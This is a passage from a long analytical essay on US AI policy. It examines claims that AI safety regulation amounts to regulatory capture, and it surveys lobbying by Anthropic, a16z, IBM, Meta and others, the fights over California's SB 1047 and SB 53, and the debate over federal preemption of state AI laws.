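Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in AI companies, applied the theory to AI on June 6, 2023. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), he cast people who sincerely fear a catastrophe as the Baptists. The Bootleggers were chief executives who would profit from a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from startups and open-source competitors. He wrote that the Bootleggers usually win and gave the example of Dodd-Frank: reformers had wanted to break up the "too big to fail" banks, but he said those banks were now much larger. Fortune (2023)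 reported that he repeated the comparison the next month on a podcast sponsored by his firm.

Andreessen changed the theory. In Yandle's story, the Sunday law puts no burden on the bootleggers, because they never sold legally, but a frontier developer has to obey the safety rule it asks for, so it gains only if the rule hurts its rivals more. That can happen, as it did with the scrubbers, but anyone who claims it has to show it from the terms of the rule.

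Andreessen also stretched the word "Bootlegger" to cover anyone who draws a salary or grant to "foster AI panic", including academics and think-tank staff. These people have an interest in keeping others concerned about AI. But they don't sell AI models, and a law that keeps competitors out of the market doesn't raise their pay. A definition this wide would also include anyone paid to argue against regulation. He conceded that attacking motives was not enough, and most of his essay is about whether the feared risks are real.

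The AI proposals seem to fit some of Yandle's clues but not others. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework named GPT-4, which was already on sale, as a model that would need a licence, so it did not favour existing models as a grandfather clause would. SB 53, California's 2025 disclosure law, is toughest on the biggest companies, the opposite of what a bootlegger would want. The clue about familiar technology does fit. SB 53 makes the largest developers publish safety protocols, and Anthropic had published its own policy in 2023, so it had less to change than a large rival that had never written one.

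### What a rule would cost

A hypothetical example shows how much exemptions matter. Suppose a safety law costs each covered developer $2 million a year, whatever its size. The figures below do not estimate the cost of any real law.

| Annual revenue | Cost with no exemption | Cost with firms below $500 million exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% of revenue | Nothing |
| $100 million | 2% | Nothing |
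| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $5 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |

Without an exemption, the smallest firm pays a fifth of its revenue, 500 times the share that the largest firm pays. That could easily close a young company or deter investors from starting one. This is the most convincing version of the capture argument, and it doesn't depend on anyone having a bad motive.

The exemption removes nearly all of that. The small firms pay nothing, and no firm pays more than 0.4%. The $500 million company still pays ten times the share that the $5 billion company does, but the burden is small for both. The exempt firms gain a small advantage over the large ones, although $2 million is too little to change which firms win the market.

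The argument is still partly right. If the duty cost $50 million, a company that had just reached the threshold would spend 10% of its revenue on compliance, which might discourage growth. Lawmakers could also lower the threshold later, once the agency and its rules exist.

For startups, delay is a bigger problem than fees. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft gave its judges 60 days to score each permit application. A large company can keep earning money from its existing products while it waits. A startup whose only product is the model under review may run out of money, even if the application fee is small.

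An exemption also does little for small firms that build on other people's models. If a large company cannot get permission to release a model's weights, startups that would have adapted the model cannot do so, even if they are exempt from the law.

The choice of threshold matters too. A threshold based only on computation would cover a well-funded new company that might train a very large model before it has any revenue, while a revenue threshold would exempt it. But a company that can afford to train such a model can probably afford the paperwork. At the $100 million threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047, compliance costs of $2 million would add 2% to the cost of training, and only 0.2% for a $1 billion training run.

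### The charge from outside the industry

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico in 2023 that lawmakers should address harms that existing systems already cause, including bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy. But she opposed licensing because only some companies could comply with it. She said a licensing regime "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further".

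She also worried that talk of extinction would distract Congress from these present harms. This is a different kind of capture from the one Andreessen described. Leading developers could benefit from safety lobbying even if Congress never required licences, because legislators would have spent their time on future models and left current products alone. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought Congress might get only "one shot" at AI before its attention moved on.

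Raji has no AI company to protect, so her objection is harder to dismiss as self-interest. Her point about licences is no stronger or weaker for coming from her, and depends on exemptions and on how the agency behaves. Her point about distraction is more doubtful, because the Blumenthal–Hawley framework paired licences with consumer protections close to the rules she wanted.

Politico also found most of the evidence that people cite about motive. By October 2023 the ties between Open Philanthropy and the leading developers were close:

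- Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, the software company of Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz.
- Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board.
- Holden Karnofsky, its former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.
- RAND's Jason Matheny had joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. RAND called him "financially disinterested".

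Suspicion is reasonable here, because people with friends, spouses and board seats at a company are unlikely to be neutral about it. But the charge is that they lobbied for rules to help Anthropic, and the record on licensing is evidence against that. RAND's Matheny recommended licences to Congress in the same year that Jack Clark of Anthropic publicly opposed them.

Anthropic also gave SB 1047 only lukewarm support. In August 2024, after the company had helped to change the bill, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to California's governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". He added that Anthropic was "not certain of this", according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). If Anthropic had seen the bill as protection from competitors, it would probably have pushed harder for it.

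### What policy experts told researchers

The best systematic evidence comes from interviews in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), for which Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked experts how companies were trying to influence American policy on general-purpose AI. They defined capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. This definition covers a company that gets a useful law weakened as well as one that gets a law passed to keep rivals out.

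Kevin Wei held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The subjects included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, think-tank experts, grant-makers and four interviewees from Europe. They spoke anonymously. Wei showed them a list of ways in which industry can influence policy, and asked which mattered most in AI. The most common answers were:

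| Channel | Interviews | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding researchers or supplying computing power they depend on |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts, or releasing only flattering ones |
| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives |
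| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored coverage and jointly hosted events |

Most interviewees did not think that AI policy had already been captured, but a majority feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. As an example of agenda-setting, they described companies telling officials that regulation would make America lose its race with China, or that safety conflicted with innovation.

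Only three interviews covered the use of regulation to harm competitors, and two of those experts doubted that it was happening. One said that developers weren't trying to keep rivals out of the market because they had yet to make money from their products. That argument is weaker now, since Anthropic alone was reportedly earning at a rate of $65 billion a year by the summer of 2026. The other expert's argument has held up better. They said that talk of regulatory barriers made no sense when a training run costs a billion dollars.

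A third remark is more useful to the critics. The former congressional staffer said that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that their competitors have to operate "at that level". Another expert worried that voluntary schemes such as Anthropic's safety policy would set the agenda for later laws. Together, these comments describe Yandle's clue about familiar technology, which SB 53 fits fairly well.

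Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and not random, that it left out people working at companies that develop general-purpose models, and that the interviews describe a period before any American rules were in force. The study counts what experts mentioned and does not measure what influence achieved. It also covered only companies, not philanthropies or advocacy groups, so it cannot show whether safety groups have captured anything. Wei was a fellow at RAND, which supported the work with gifts from its donors and whose chief executive had recommended licensing. None of this makes the findings wrong, but the study is better evidence about corporate lobbying in general than about the dispute over safety groups.

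### Sacks against Anthropic

On October 13, 2025, Clark published the essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, based on a speech he had given, in his newsletter. He argued that signs of "situational awareness" in AI systems point to something inside them that nobody can fully explain or predict. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", a line that Quartz quoted in *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*.

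Sacks, a venture capitalist and White House adviser, replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also claimed that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas.

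In his post, Sacks made claims about both motive and effect, but he did not say which rule would hurt which startup. The obvious candidate was SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to do so.

Anthropic replied more fully a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). Amodei wrote that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He said the company preferred a federal standard and had backed a state law only because Congress was too slow. He also said that damaging startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. The investor Reid Hoffman took Anthropic's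 side (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

The exemption is the best of these answers because it directly addresses the effect on small firms. The point about customers is weaker. It gives Anthropic a reason to care about startups that buy its models, but not about those that want to train competing ones, which are the firms that a rule shaped by regulatory capture would hurt. The exemption also does not rule out that Anthropic is seeking an advantage over companies its own size, although that would be quite different from what Sacks alleged.

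Sacks returned to the subject in August 2026, after leaving the government. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) describes the exchange, which began when the investor Gavin Baker criticised Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and Sacks repeated the capture charge. Amodei replied to Baker on X that many people in Silicon Valley assume all regulation leads to capture, while people elsewhere assume it restrains corporations, and that the truth depends on what is in the rule. He said Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that would slow the frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Sacks then compared an AI agency to the Department of Motor Vehicles, a state agency that Americans associate with long waits, and predicted queues of models awaiting approval.

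Kahn sided mostly with Amodei. Restaurants in San Francisco have to follow many rules, he wrote, and large chains probably find this easier than family businesses do. Yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants and safer food. Kahn is right to accept that rules have some effect on competition and to weigh that effect against the benefit. But a restaurant is much cheaper to start than a frontier AI developer, and a rule that stops one company does much more damage when only a handful can compete.

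Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture was stronger by then than it had been in 2025. Anthropic had first opposed licences, then supported a disclosure law, and then proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. That proposal would give an agency the sort of power Stigler warned about. An exemption for small companies would reduce the danger, but a challenger that outgrew it would still need the agency's approval to compete at the frontier.

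### The same test for the opponents

Andreessen's firm, a16z, has used the bootlegger theory to explain its own political spending. In *The Precautionary Empire*, it describes advocacy groups as a mixture of idealists and opportunists whose work protects incumbents, and says this is why it built a political programme to defend "builders and innovators". The firm also helps fund the election network Leading the Future. The theory applies equally well to the firm's own programme. Yandle wrote that regulation relieves some and burdens others, so removing it also creates winners and losers.

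The opposition has its own Baptists, including libertarians and accelerationists who sincerely think that regulation will cost lives and prosperity. It also includes people who stand to make money, such as AI investors, whose holdings are likely to be worth more if AI companies face fewer duties and less liability. Two of the Alliance for the Future's board members ran startups. Wei and colleagues questioned the sincerity of capture accusations from companies that benefit from making them, and cited Andreessen and his firm among the examples.

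The effect of defeating a bill again depends on the bill. Defeating a licensing law could help small developers, particularly those that rely on open models, while defeating a law with a $500 million exemption mainly helps companies above that threshold. In the example above, repeal would save the $10 million startup nothing and the $5 billion company $2 million a year. The opponents answer that the cost of complying with many states' laws adds up, and that not every state will exempt small firms. That is a fair argument for a single national rule, which Amodei says he also wants.

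Incumbents are also divided over safety rules, which does not fit the simple version of the charge. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, urged California's governor to avoid rules that might drive startups out of the state, according to AiNews' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53*. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, called the letter "misleading garbage". OpenAI was far too large to need the exemption, so it was speaking up for startups while opposing duties that would have applied to OpenAI itself.

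Industry also has the larger presence in Washington. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which companies and trade associations had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI there in 2023. One trade association spent $25 million on advertisements about the benefits of AI. If capture means that private interests get their way at the public's expense, spending on this scale deserves at least as much scrutiny as grants to think tanks. It does not prove capture either, since the resulting policy might be good.

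Anthropic has given money to Public First, an election network that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. In 2023 critics had to infer a corporate interest from Moskovitz's investments and from ties by marriage. Now a leading developer is directly funding efforts to elect the politicians who may write its rules, which is what both Stigler and Yandle would expect of an industry that wanted regulation for its own benefit. Anthropic may well believe everything it says about the risks. Voters can't verify that, so the test available to them is whether the bills these candidates support bind Anthropic at least as tightly as its smaller competitors.

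## Which companies lobbied against licensing in 2023 and 2024?

IBM and Meta led the corporate lobbying against AI licences. In May 2024 Politico described a loosely coordinated campaign in Washington that also included the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), smaller AI startups and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They told lawmakers that AI was more of a business opportunity than a threat to human survival, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

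The members made their money in different ways:

| Member | Business | Federal lobbying on all subjects |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | AI software and services for other businesses | $2 million in the second quarter of 2024, $940,000 in the third |
| Meta | Advertising on social networks; gives away its Llama models | $19.3 million in 2023, $24.2 million in 2024 |
| Nvidia | Chips for training and running AI | Rose from $640,000 to $4.9 million in 2025 |
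| a16z | Stakes in startups, including AI companies | $950,000 in 2023, $1.7 million in 2024 |
| Charles Koch | An industrial conglomerate | No single figure, because he works through several groups |

The amounts for Meta and a16z come from Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025), those for IBM from Axios (2024) and those for Nvidia from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. None of them measures spending on AI alone. Meta's total is the most misleading because the top three bills it lobbied on in 2024 were all about protecting children online, according to Neowin's *Here is how much US tech firms spent on lobbying*. OpenAI spent $1.7 million that year, the same as a16z.

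It is hard to tell how closely the members worked together. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* names both IBM and a16z as clients of the lobbyist Bruce Mehlman, but a lobbyist's clients can want different things.

### The case for open models

IBM had taken its position a year before Politico's article. At the May 2023 hearing where Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency, IBM's Christina Montgomery asked Congress to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery* (2023), she compared AI to a wrench, which can assemble a desk or help build an airplane. The rules for desks and airplanes have little to do with the wrench and differ because people use the two products differently. IBM also warned, in a statement that IT-Online carried, that licensing risked regulatory capture.

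IBM did want some rules. Montgomery asked Congress to make developers disclose technical information about their models, and to require tests for bias in high-risk uses such as credit and policing. She also said companies should have an AI ethics board, or be required to have one. IBM already had an ethics board and published "AI Factsheets" about its models. Critics of Anthropic say its support for SB 53 follows the same pattern of a company asking the law to require what it already does.

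In December 2023 IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance to promote open AI, with more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including the chipmakers AMD and Intel, NASA and many universities. Maginative's *IBM and Meta Form The AI Alliance* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were absent. An opinion piece in Fortune (2023) said the group would make the case for open innovation to audiences including "policy and regulatory bodies".

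Members of this camp accused their closed competitors of regulatory capture. Meta's Yann LeCun complained of "massive corporate lobbying" by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (O'Brien, 2023, *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*). Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, compared the closed competitors to Microsoft, which had opposed open-source programs that competed with Windows and Office. IBM had backed one of these, Linux, in the 1990s.

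Both companies had commercial reasons to prefer openness. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it can afford to give models away, and a free model limits what OpenAI or Google can charge for theirs. IBM can sell services to businesses whichever model they choose. Scholars quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023) wrote that companies were using openness as "a rhetorical wand" to strengthen their positions. Closed developers had commercial motives too, as Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted in O'Brien's article.

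Sutskever also objected on safety grounds, because a future system might be able to set up its own biological laboratory. David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, thought open models were already dangerous because people could use them for election disinformation. President Biden took neither side in his executive order. He recognised that open weights could bring large benefits, warned that users could strip out a model's safeguards, and asked the Commerce Department to study the matter.

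In July 2024, the department's telecommunications agency recommended that the government keep supporting open AI models while collecting better information for future decisions, according to Tech Policy Press. This was a success for supporters of open models because it came from an administration that took the risks seriously. The agency's judgement was about the models of 2024, so it wanted to keep monitoring them as they developed.

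The same companies were still making the case in July 2026, when Meta, Nvidia and IBM signed an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models, according to The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*. Microsoft also signed this time, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not. IBM (2026) called openness "a design requirement" for AI that had become critical infrastructure. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, was open to government security reviews if they took days or weeks, according to Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*.

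### Competition with China

The argument about China appealed to members of both parties. If a licence delays American models by months, Chinese developers get that time to catch up, and the United States may end up with less influence over how the world uses AI.

Nvidia had the most direct stake in licensing. It sells more chips when more companies train models, and the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft would have required permits for the hardware itself. Nvidia also wanted to sell chips to China. A company can consistently oppose both domestic licences and export controls because both reduce its sales, but it is harder to justify both positions by the need to stay ahead of China. It is similarly hard to defend open models on those grounds, because Chinese developers can download them too.

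Koch had much less to gain from any particular AI rule. His company's main businesses include oil refining, chemicals and paper, and his political network has fought regulation in many industries for decades. In Bruce Yandle's terms, he looks more like a Baptist than a bootlegger, although his company would benefit from weaker federal regulation in general. Americans for Prosperity, the group he co-founded, organised the January 2026 coalition letter on preemption.

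### Why does a large investor speak for "Little Tech"?

On July 5, 2024, a16z's founders published *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), a political programme for startups, or "Little Tech" as opposed to Big Tech. They called bad government policy the greatest threat to these companies. In their account, a successful startup grows into an incumbent and then lobbies for "a wall of laws and regulations" that new startups cannot climb. They added that startups lose these fights partly because they don't show up in Washington the way big companies do.

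They promised to support politicians who support Little Tech, oppose those who oppose it, and work with anyone in between, regardless of party or other issues. Their grievances included federal action against cryptocurrency companies, a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, and regulators who stopped big companies from buying startups. On AI, they said only that agencies were about to treat it as they had treated cryptocurrency, without naming any rule. They also wanted more skilled immigration, nuclear power and defence contracts for new companies.

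A16z managed $90 billion by 2026, according to *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026), but it speaks for small firms because it owns parts of them. A venture capital firm buys shares in young companies, most of which fail, and relies on a few big successes to cover the losses. A licensing requirement that keeps a startup out of the market can destroy the value of those shares, so investors and founders share an interest in opposing it.

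Venture investors and founders have different interests when it comes to acquisitions. An investor often profits when a large company buys a startup it has backed, which explains the complaint about blocked acquisitions. A founder who hopes to compete with Google may be glad if regulators stop Google from buying other competitors. Andreessen also sat on Meta's board, so he had a duty to one of the world's largest technology companies while speaking for Little Tech.

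In *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, Dave Karpf (2024), a political scientist at George Washington University, dismissed a16z's agenda as an investor's wish list and argued that the firm opposes Big Tech only where those companies compete with its own startups. He counted nearly $50 million in a16z donations to political action committees since December 2023, almost thirty times what the firm spent on federal lobbying in all of 2024. Most of the money went to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC, so the total should not be counted as spending against AI rules.

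Karpf is right that the agenda closely follows the firm's investments. But that doesn't refute the argument that licensing makes it harder for new companies to enter the market, which would apply to a licensing agency no matter who made the argument. The agenda is less convincing against a rule that exempts startups.

On July 16, 2024, a16z's founders compared the two presidential candidates' technology policies in a podcast episode, *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), and said they would support Donald Trump. By February 2026, White House officials considering a move on AI regularly called a16z before any other outside group, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026).

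### Did the lobbying change lawmakers' minds?

Politico wrote that the campaign had already caused key lawmakers to soften their warnings about advanced AI. Politico's main examples were Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Jay Obernolte, the Californians who led the House task force on AI.

Of the two, Lieu had changed his position more. In January 2023 he wrote that AI "freaked" him out and called for a dedicated agency to regulate it. By May 2024 he was telling Politico that fear of frontier models was not enough, and that he would need to know what specific harm a law was meant to stop. But even in 2023 he thought Congress should study AI first. He proposed a commission to recommend how the agency should work, and that June he introduced a bipartisan bill to create the commission, months before IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance.

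Obernolte is a weaker example because he already agreed with much of what IBM said. In April 2024, after months of conversations with IBM and its allies, he called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path" and said his colleagues had become more realistic about the dangers. But he has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, and as early as March 2023 he told reporters that evil robots were not the main danger. He did not oppose all federal rules, and later worked with the Democrat Lori Trahan on a bill that, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*, was expected to reflect some state standards.

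Senator Todd Young of Indiana may be a better case than Obernolte. In April 2024 he was reportedly planning a bill to license advanced models. The next month he told Politico that people who learned more about the models became more comfortable with the steps the government had already taken.

Lobbyists put a lot of work into teaching lawmakers about AI. Craig Albright of the Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, called this "the primary thing that we do" in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. He said members of Congress wanted to learn. By choosing which risks and costs to explain, a company can influence a busy legislator without asking for a vote. Fellows whose salaries came from safety donors offered the same offices similar teaching.

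The number of federal lobbyists who worked on AI at least once during the year rose from 1,332 in 2022 to 3,101 in 2024, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. More than 1,100 lobbied the White House on AI in 2023, Public Citizen found in *AI Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (2024). These counts include people who lobbied mostly on other issues and people who wanted stricter rules.

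Licensing would have struggled even without the lobbying against it. By the spring of 2024, the public had used GPT-4 for a year without a catastrophe. Safety advocates could fairly reply that their warnings were about later systems, but they had little evidence of harm to show a legislator who asked for it. Lieu's question was reasonable, regardless of who suggested it to him.

The House task force had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so its leaders needed proposals both parties could accept, and many Republicans disliked the idea of a new agency. Congress also had little time in an election year. By October, Axios reported, technology lobbyists had turned to the spending and defence bills that Congress had to pass, because almost nothing else was likely to get through.

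Politico's evidence of influence is that lawmakers sounded less worried after meeting the lobbyists. The lobbying probably had some effect, particularly on members who knew little about AI and heard the companies' account first. But this evidence doesn't show that Congress would have passed a licensing law without the lobbying, which is doubtful given the obstacles.

### SB 1047

The opponents' first large test was in California, over a bill that did not require developers to get a licence or official approval before releasing a model. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, submit them to the state attorney general, and be able to turn off the models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed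 by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and developers could be liable if they failed to do so, according to Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*.

Meta and a16z opposed the bill, but so did OpenAI, a closed developer whose chief executive had asked the Senate for much stricter regulation. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was training models of this size, supported it. The division between open and closed developers therefore explains less about the positions on this bill than it did about those in Washington in 2023.

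In August 2024, eight California Democrats in the House, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. They argued that the science of testing models was too immature for such a law and that the law could discourage open models. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker, also publicly opposed the bill that month. All were senior members of Newsom's own party, and several represented districts where technology companies are major employers and donors.

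Opponents had already misstated what the bill said about perjury and shutting down open models. OpenAI warned that the bill would drive companies out of California. Wiener replied that moving its headquarters would not exempt a company, because the bill covered any developer doing business in the state. He was right about the bill's reach, though a company might still leave in protest or because it expected worse laws to follow.

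Wiener accepted major amendments that month, several of them at Anthropic's suggestion:

- They removed the proposed Frontier Model Division, the new agency that the Alliance for the Future had warned about, but kept the Board of Frontier Models and enlarged it from five members to nine.
- Developers no longer had to certify their safety plans under penalty of perjury.
- The attorney general could no longer seek penalties for poor safety practices before any harm or imminent threat had occurred.
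- Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, a familiar legal standard, where the earlier text had demanded "reasonable assurance".
- Anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting an existing model would not count as its developer.

These changes met several objections, especially those about startups and open models, but most opponents did not change their position. The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 41 votes to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

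Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

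Newsom's point about high-risk settings is close to Montgomery's wrench. It is reasonable for a bank's credit score, but it fits SB 1047 poorly. A developer would have written one safety plan for the whole model, not for each function, so the basic functions would have added little to the burden. A model that can help design a weapon is also dangerous wherever someone runs it. His point about smaller models instead supports a law that covers more developers, which the opponents did not want. In TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much.

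Newsom rejected some of the opponents' other arguments. He disagreed that there was no problem to solve, and thought a California-only law might be justified if Congress did not act. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He wanted a law better grounded in evidence, and asked a group of experts including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, to help develop one. Li had publicly opposed the bill, and a16z was an investor in her startup, World Labs.

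After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him for protecting California's place as a hub of innovation. Newsom had pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state. The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, used the same number in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) to argue that the veto was a setback for the whole world.

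There is better evidence that lobbying mattered in California than in Congress. After the bill passed, only the governor could stop it, and companies and prominent members of his party publicly urged him to veto it. His reasons for the veto only partly match theirs, so he may have had doubts of his own, but it is hard to believe that the pressure made no difference.

### The repeal of Biden's AI order

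On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The order had required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government, but not to obtain licences. It had also assigned AI work to many federal agencies.

The opponents got the repeal they wanted, but the election explains it better than their lobbying does. By December 2023, Trump had promised to cancel the order, and the Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024, about a week before a16z's founders endorsed him. Their support may have strengthened a commitment he had already made.

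The repeal ended the reporting duty and left companies without a settled federal rule for their most capable models. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 some AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were calling his improvised restrictions on AI worse than anything Biden had proposed.

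## Why did the fight move from licensing to state laws?

By the spring of 2025, the opponents had little left to defeat in Washington. No federal licensing bill was advancing, and President Trump had revoked Biden's order. But by July 10, state legislatures had introduced 1,134 AI bills that year and enacted 131 of them, according to CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). CCIA, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, is a trade group that lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. Some of the country's largest technology companies had campaigned for months to stop a single state bill, SB 1047. Preemption offered a way to deal with all the state bills together.

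Preempting state laws was harder than blocking licensing. The opponents could block licensing as long as Congress did nothing, but preemption required Congress to pass a law, so gridlock now worked against them. They therefore kept trying to attach preemption to bills that Congress had to pass, and when that failed, the White House turned to executive action.

### How preemption works

Under the Constitution, federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. Congress can also specify in a statute which state laws the statute overrides, which is called express preemption. For example, a federal cigarette law bars states from imposing their own health-based requirements on advertising for cigarettes whose packs carry the federal label.

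In implied preemption, a court finds that federal law overrides a state law even though Congress has not mentioned state law. This may be because a company can't obey both laws, or because the state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted to achieve. The obstacle test is looser, so it gives a challenger more room to argue. A court can also decide that Congress meant only federal law to govern a whole field.

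A president has no general power to cancel state laws by order, and a federal agency can displace them only with power that Congress has given it. The Supreme Court set this limit on agencies in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), which the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and 20 other attorneys general cited against the Trump administration's plans. They also cited a 1985 case in which the Court was even more reluctant to infer preemption from detailed regulations than from detailed statutes, because agencies deal with everything in detail.

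The federal government can also attach conditions to the money it gives states. A state that refuses the money can keep its law, so this isn't preemption in the strict sense, and how well it works depends on how much the state needs the funds. In the AI dispute the money has mostly come from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.5 billion fund for extending internet access.

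### The "patchwork" argument

Supporters of preemption say that fifty different sets of rules would be unworkable for products sold nationwide. R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) argues this most fully. It argues that a company generally cannot build fifty versions of the same model, so it designs for the strictest large state, and California's rules become national ones. R Street calls this the "Sacramento effect" and thinks it hurts small firms most. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, cited a survey in which 65% of small businesses were concerned about rising costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. *ATR Backs Senate Commerce's AI Moratorium*, from the conservative group Americans for Tax Reform, compares AI with internet access, which Congress had already stopped states from taxing.

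The Sacramento effect is a real concern, but it is a different problem from a patchwork. If companies follow California's rules everywhere, they follow one set of rules, and the complaint is that Californians wrote them. Companies can obey fifty sets of rules unless one state demands what another forbids. At a Washington panel in December 2026, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave an example from online safety, where laws require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. The state laws on frontier models are more alike, and a developer could probably publish much the same safety plan under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

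Counting bills also makes the patchwork of state laws look worse than it is. More than 80% of state AI bills never advanced past introduction, according to the *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), and most covered one narrow use. EPIC, a privacy group that has opposed every federal attempt at preemption since late 2025, listed bills that set up task forces, punished sexual deepfakes and recognised "CyberBay", near Tampa, as a region for AI innovation.

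By July 10, 2025, Texas had enacted 12 AI laws, Utah and North Dakota 10 each, and California three, according to CCIA's table. California's total was low partly because its governor did not sign SB 53 until September. Still, Republican states would have lost a good deal of their own legislation under a federal ban, which helps to explain what happened in the Senate.

Critics of preemption also reject the comparison between one federal standard and fifty state ones. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off at the Knees*, an essay on the New York State Senate's website, argued that the real choice was between state laws and "essentially zero" lasting federal law. That was accurate in 2025, but it would stop being true if Congress passed a serious national law, which some supporters of preemption also want.

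### Where the $600 billion comes from

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. He had published a much lower figure six months earlier in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025).

| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from using AI | 25% | 15% |
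| Extra AI adoption credited to preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Savings on federal contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
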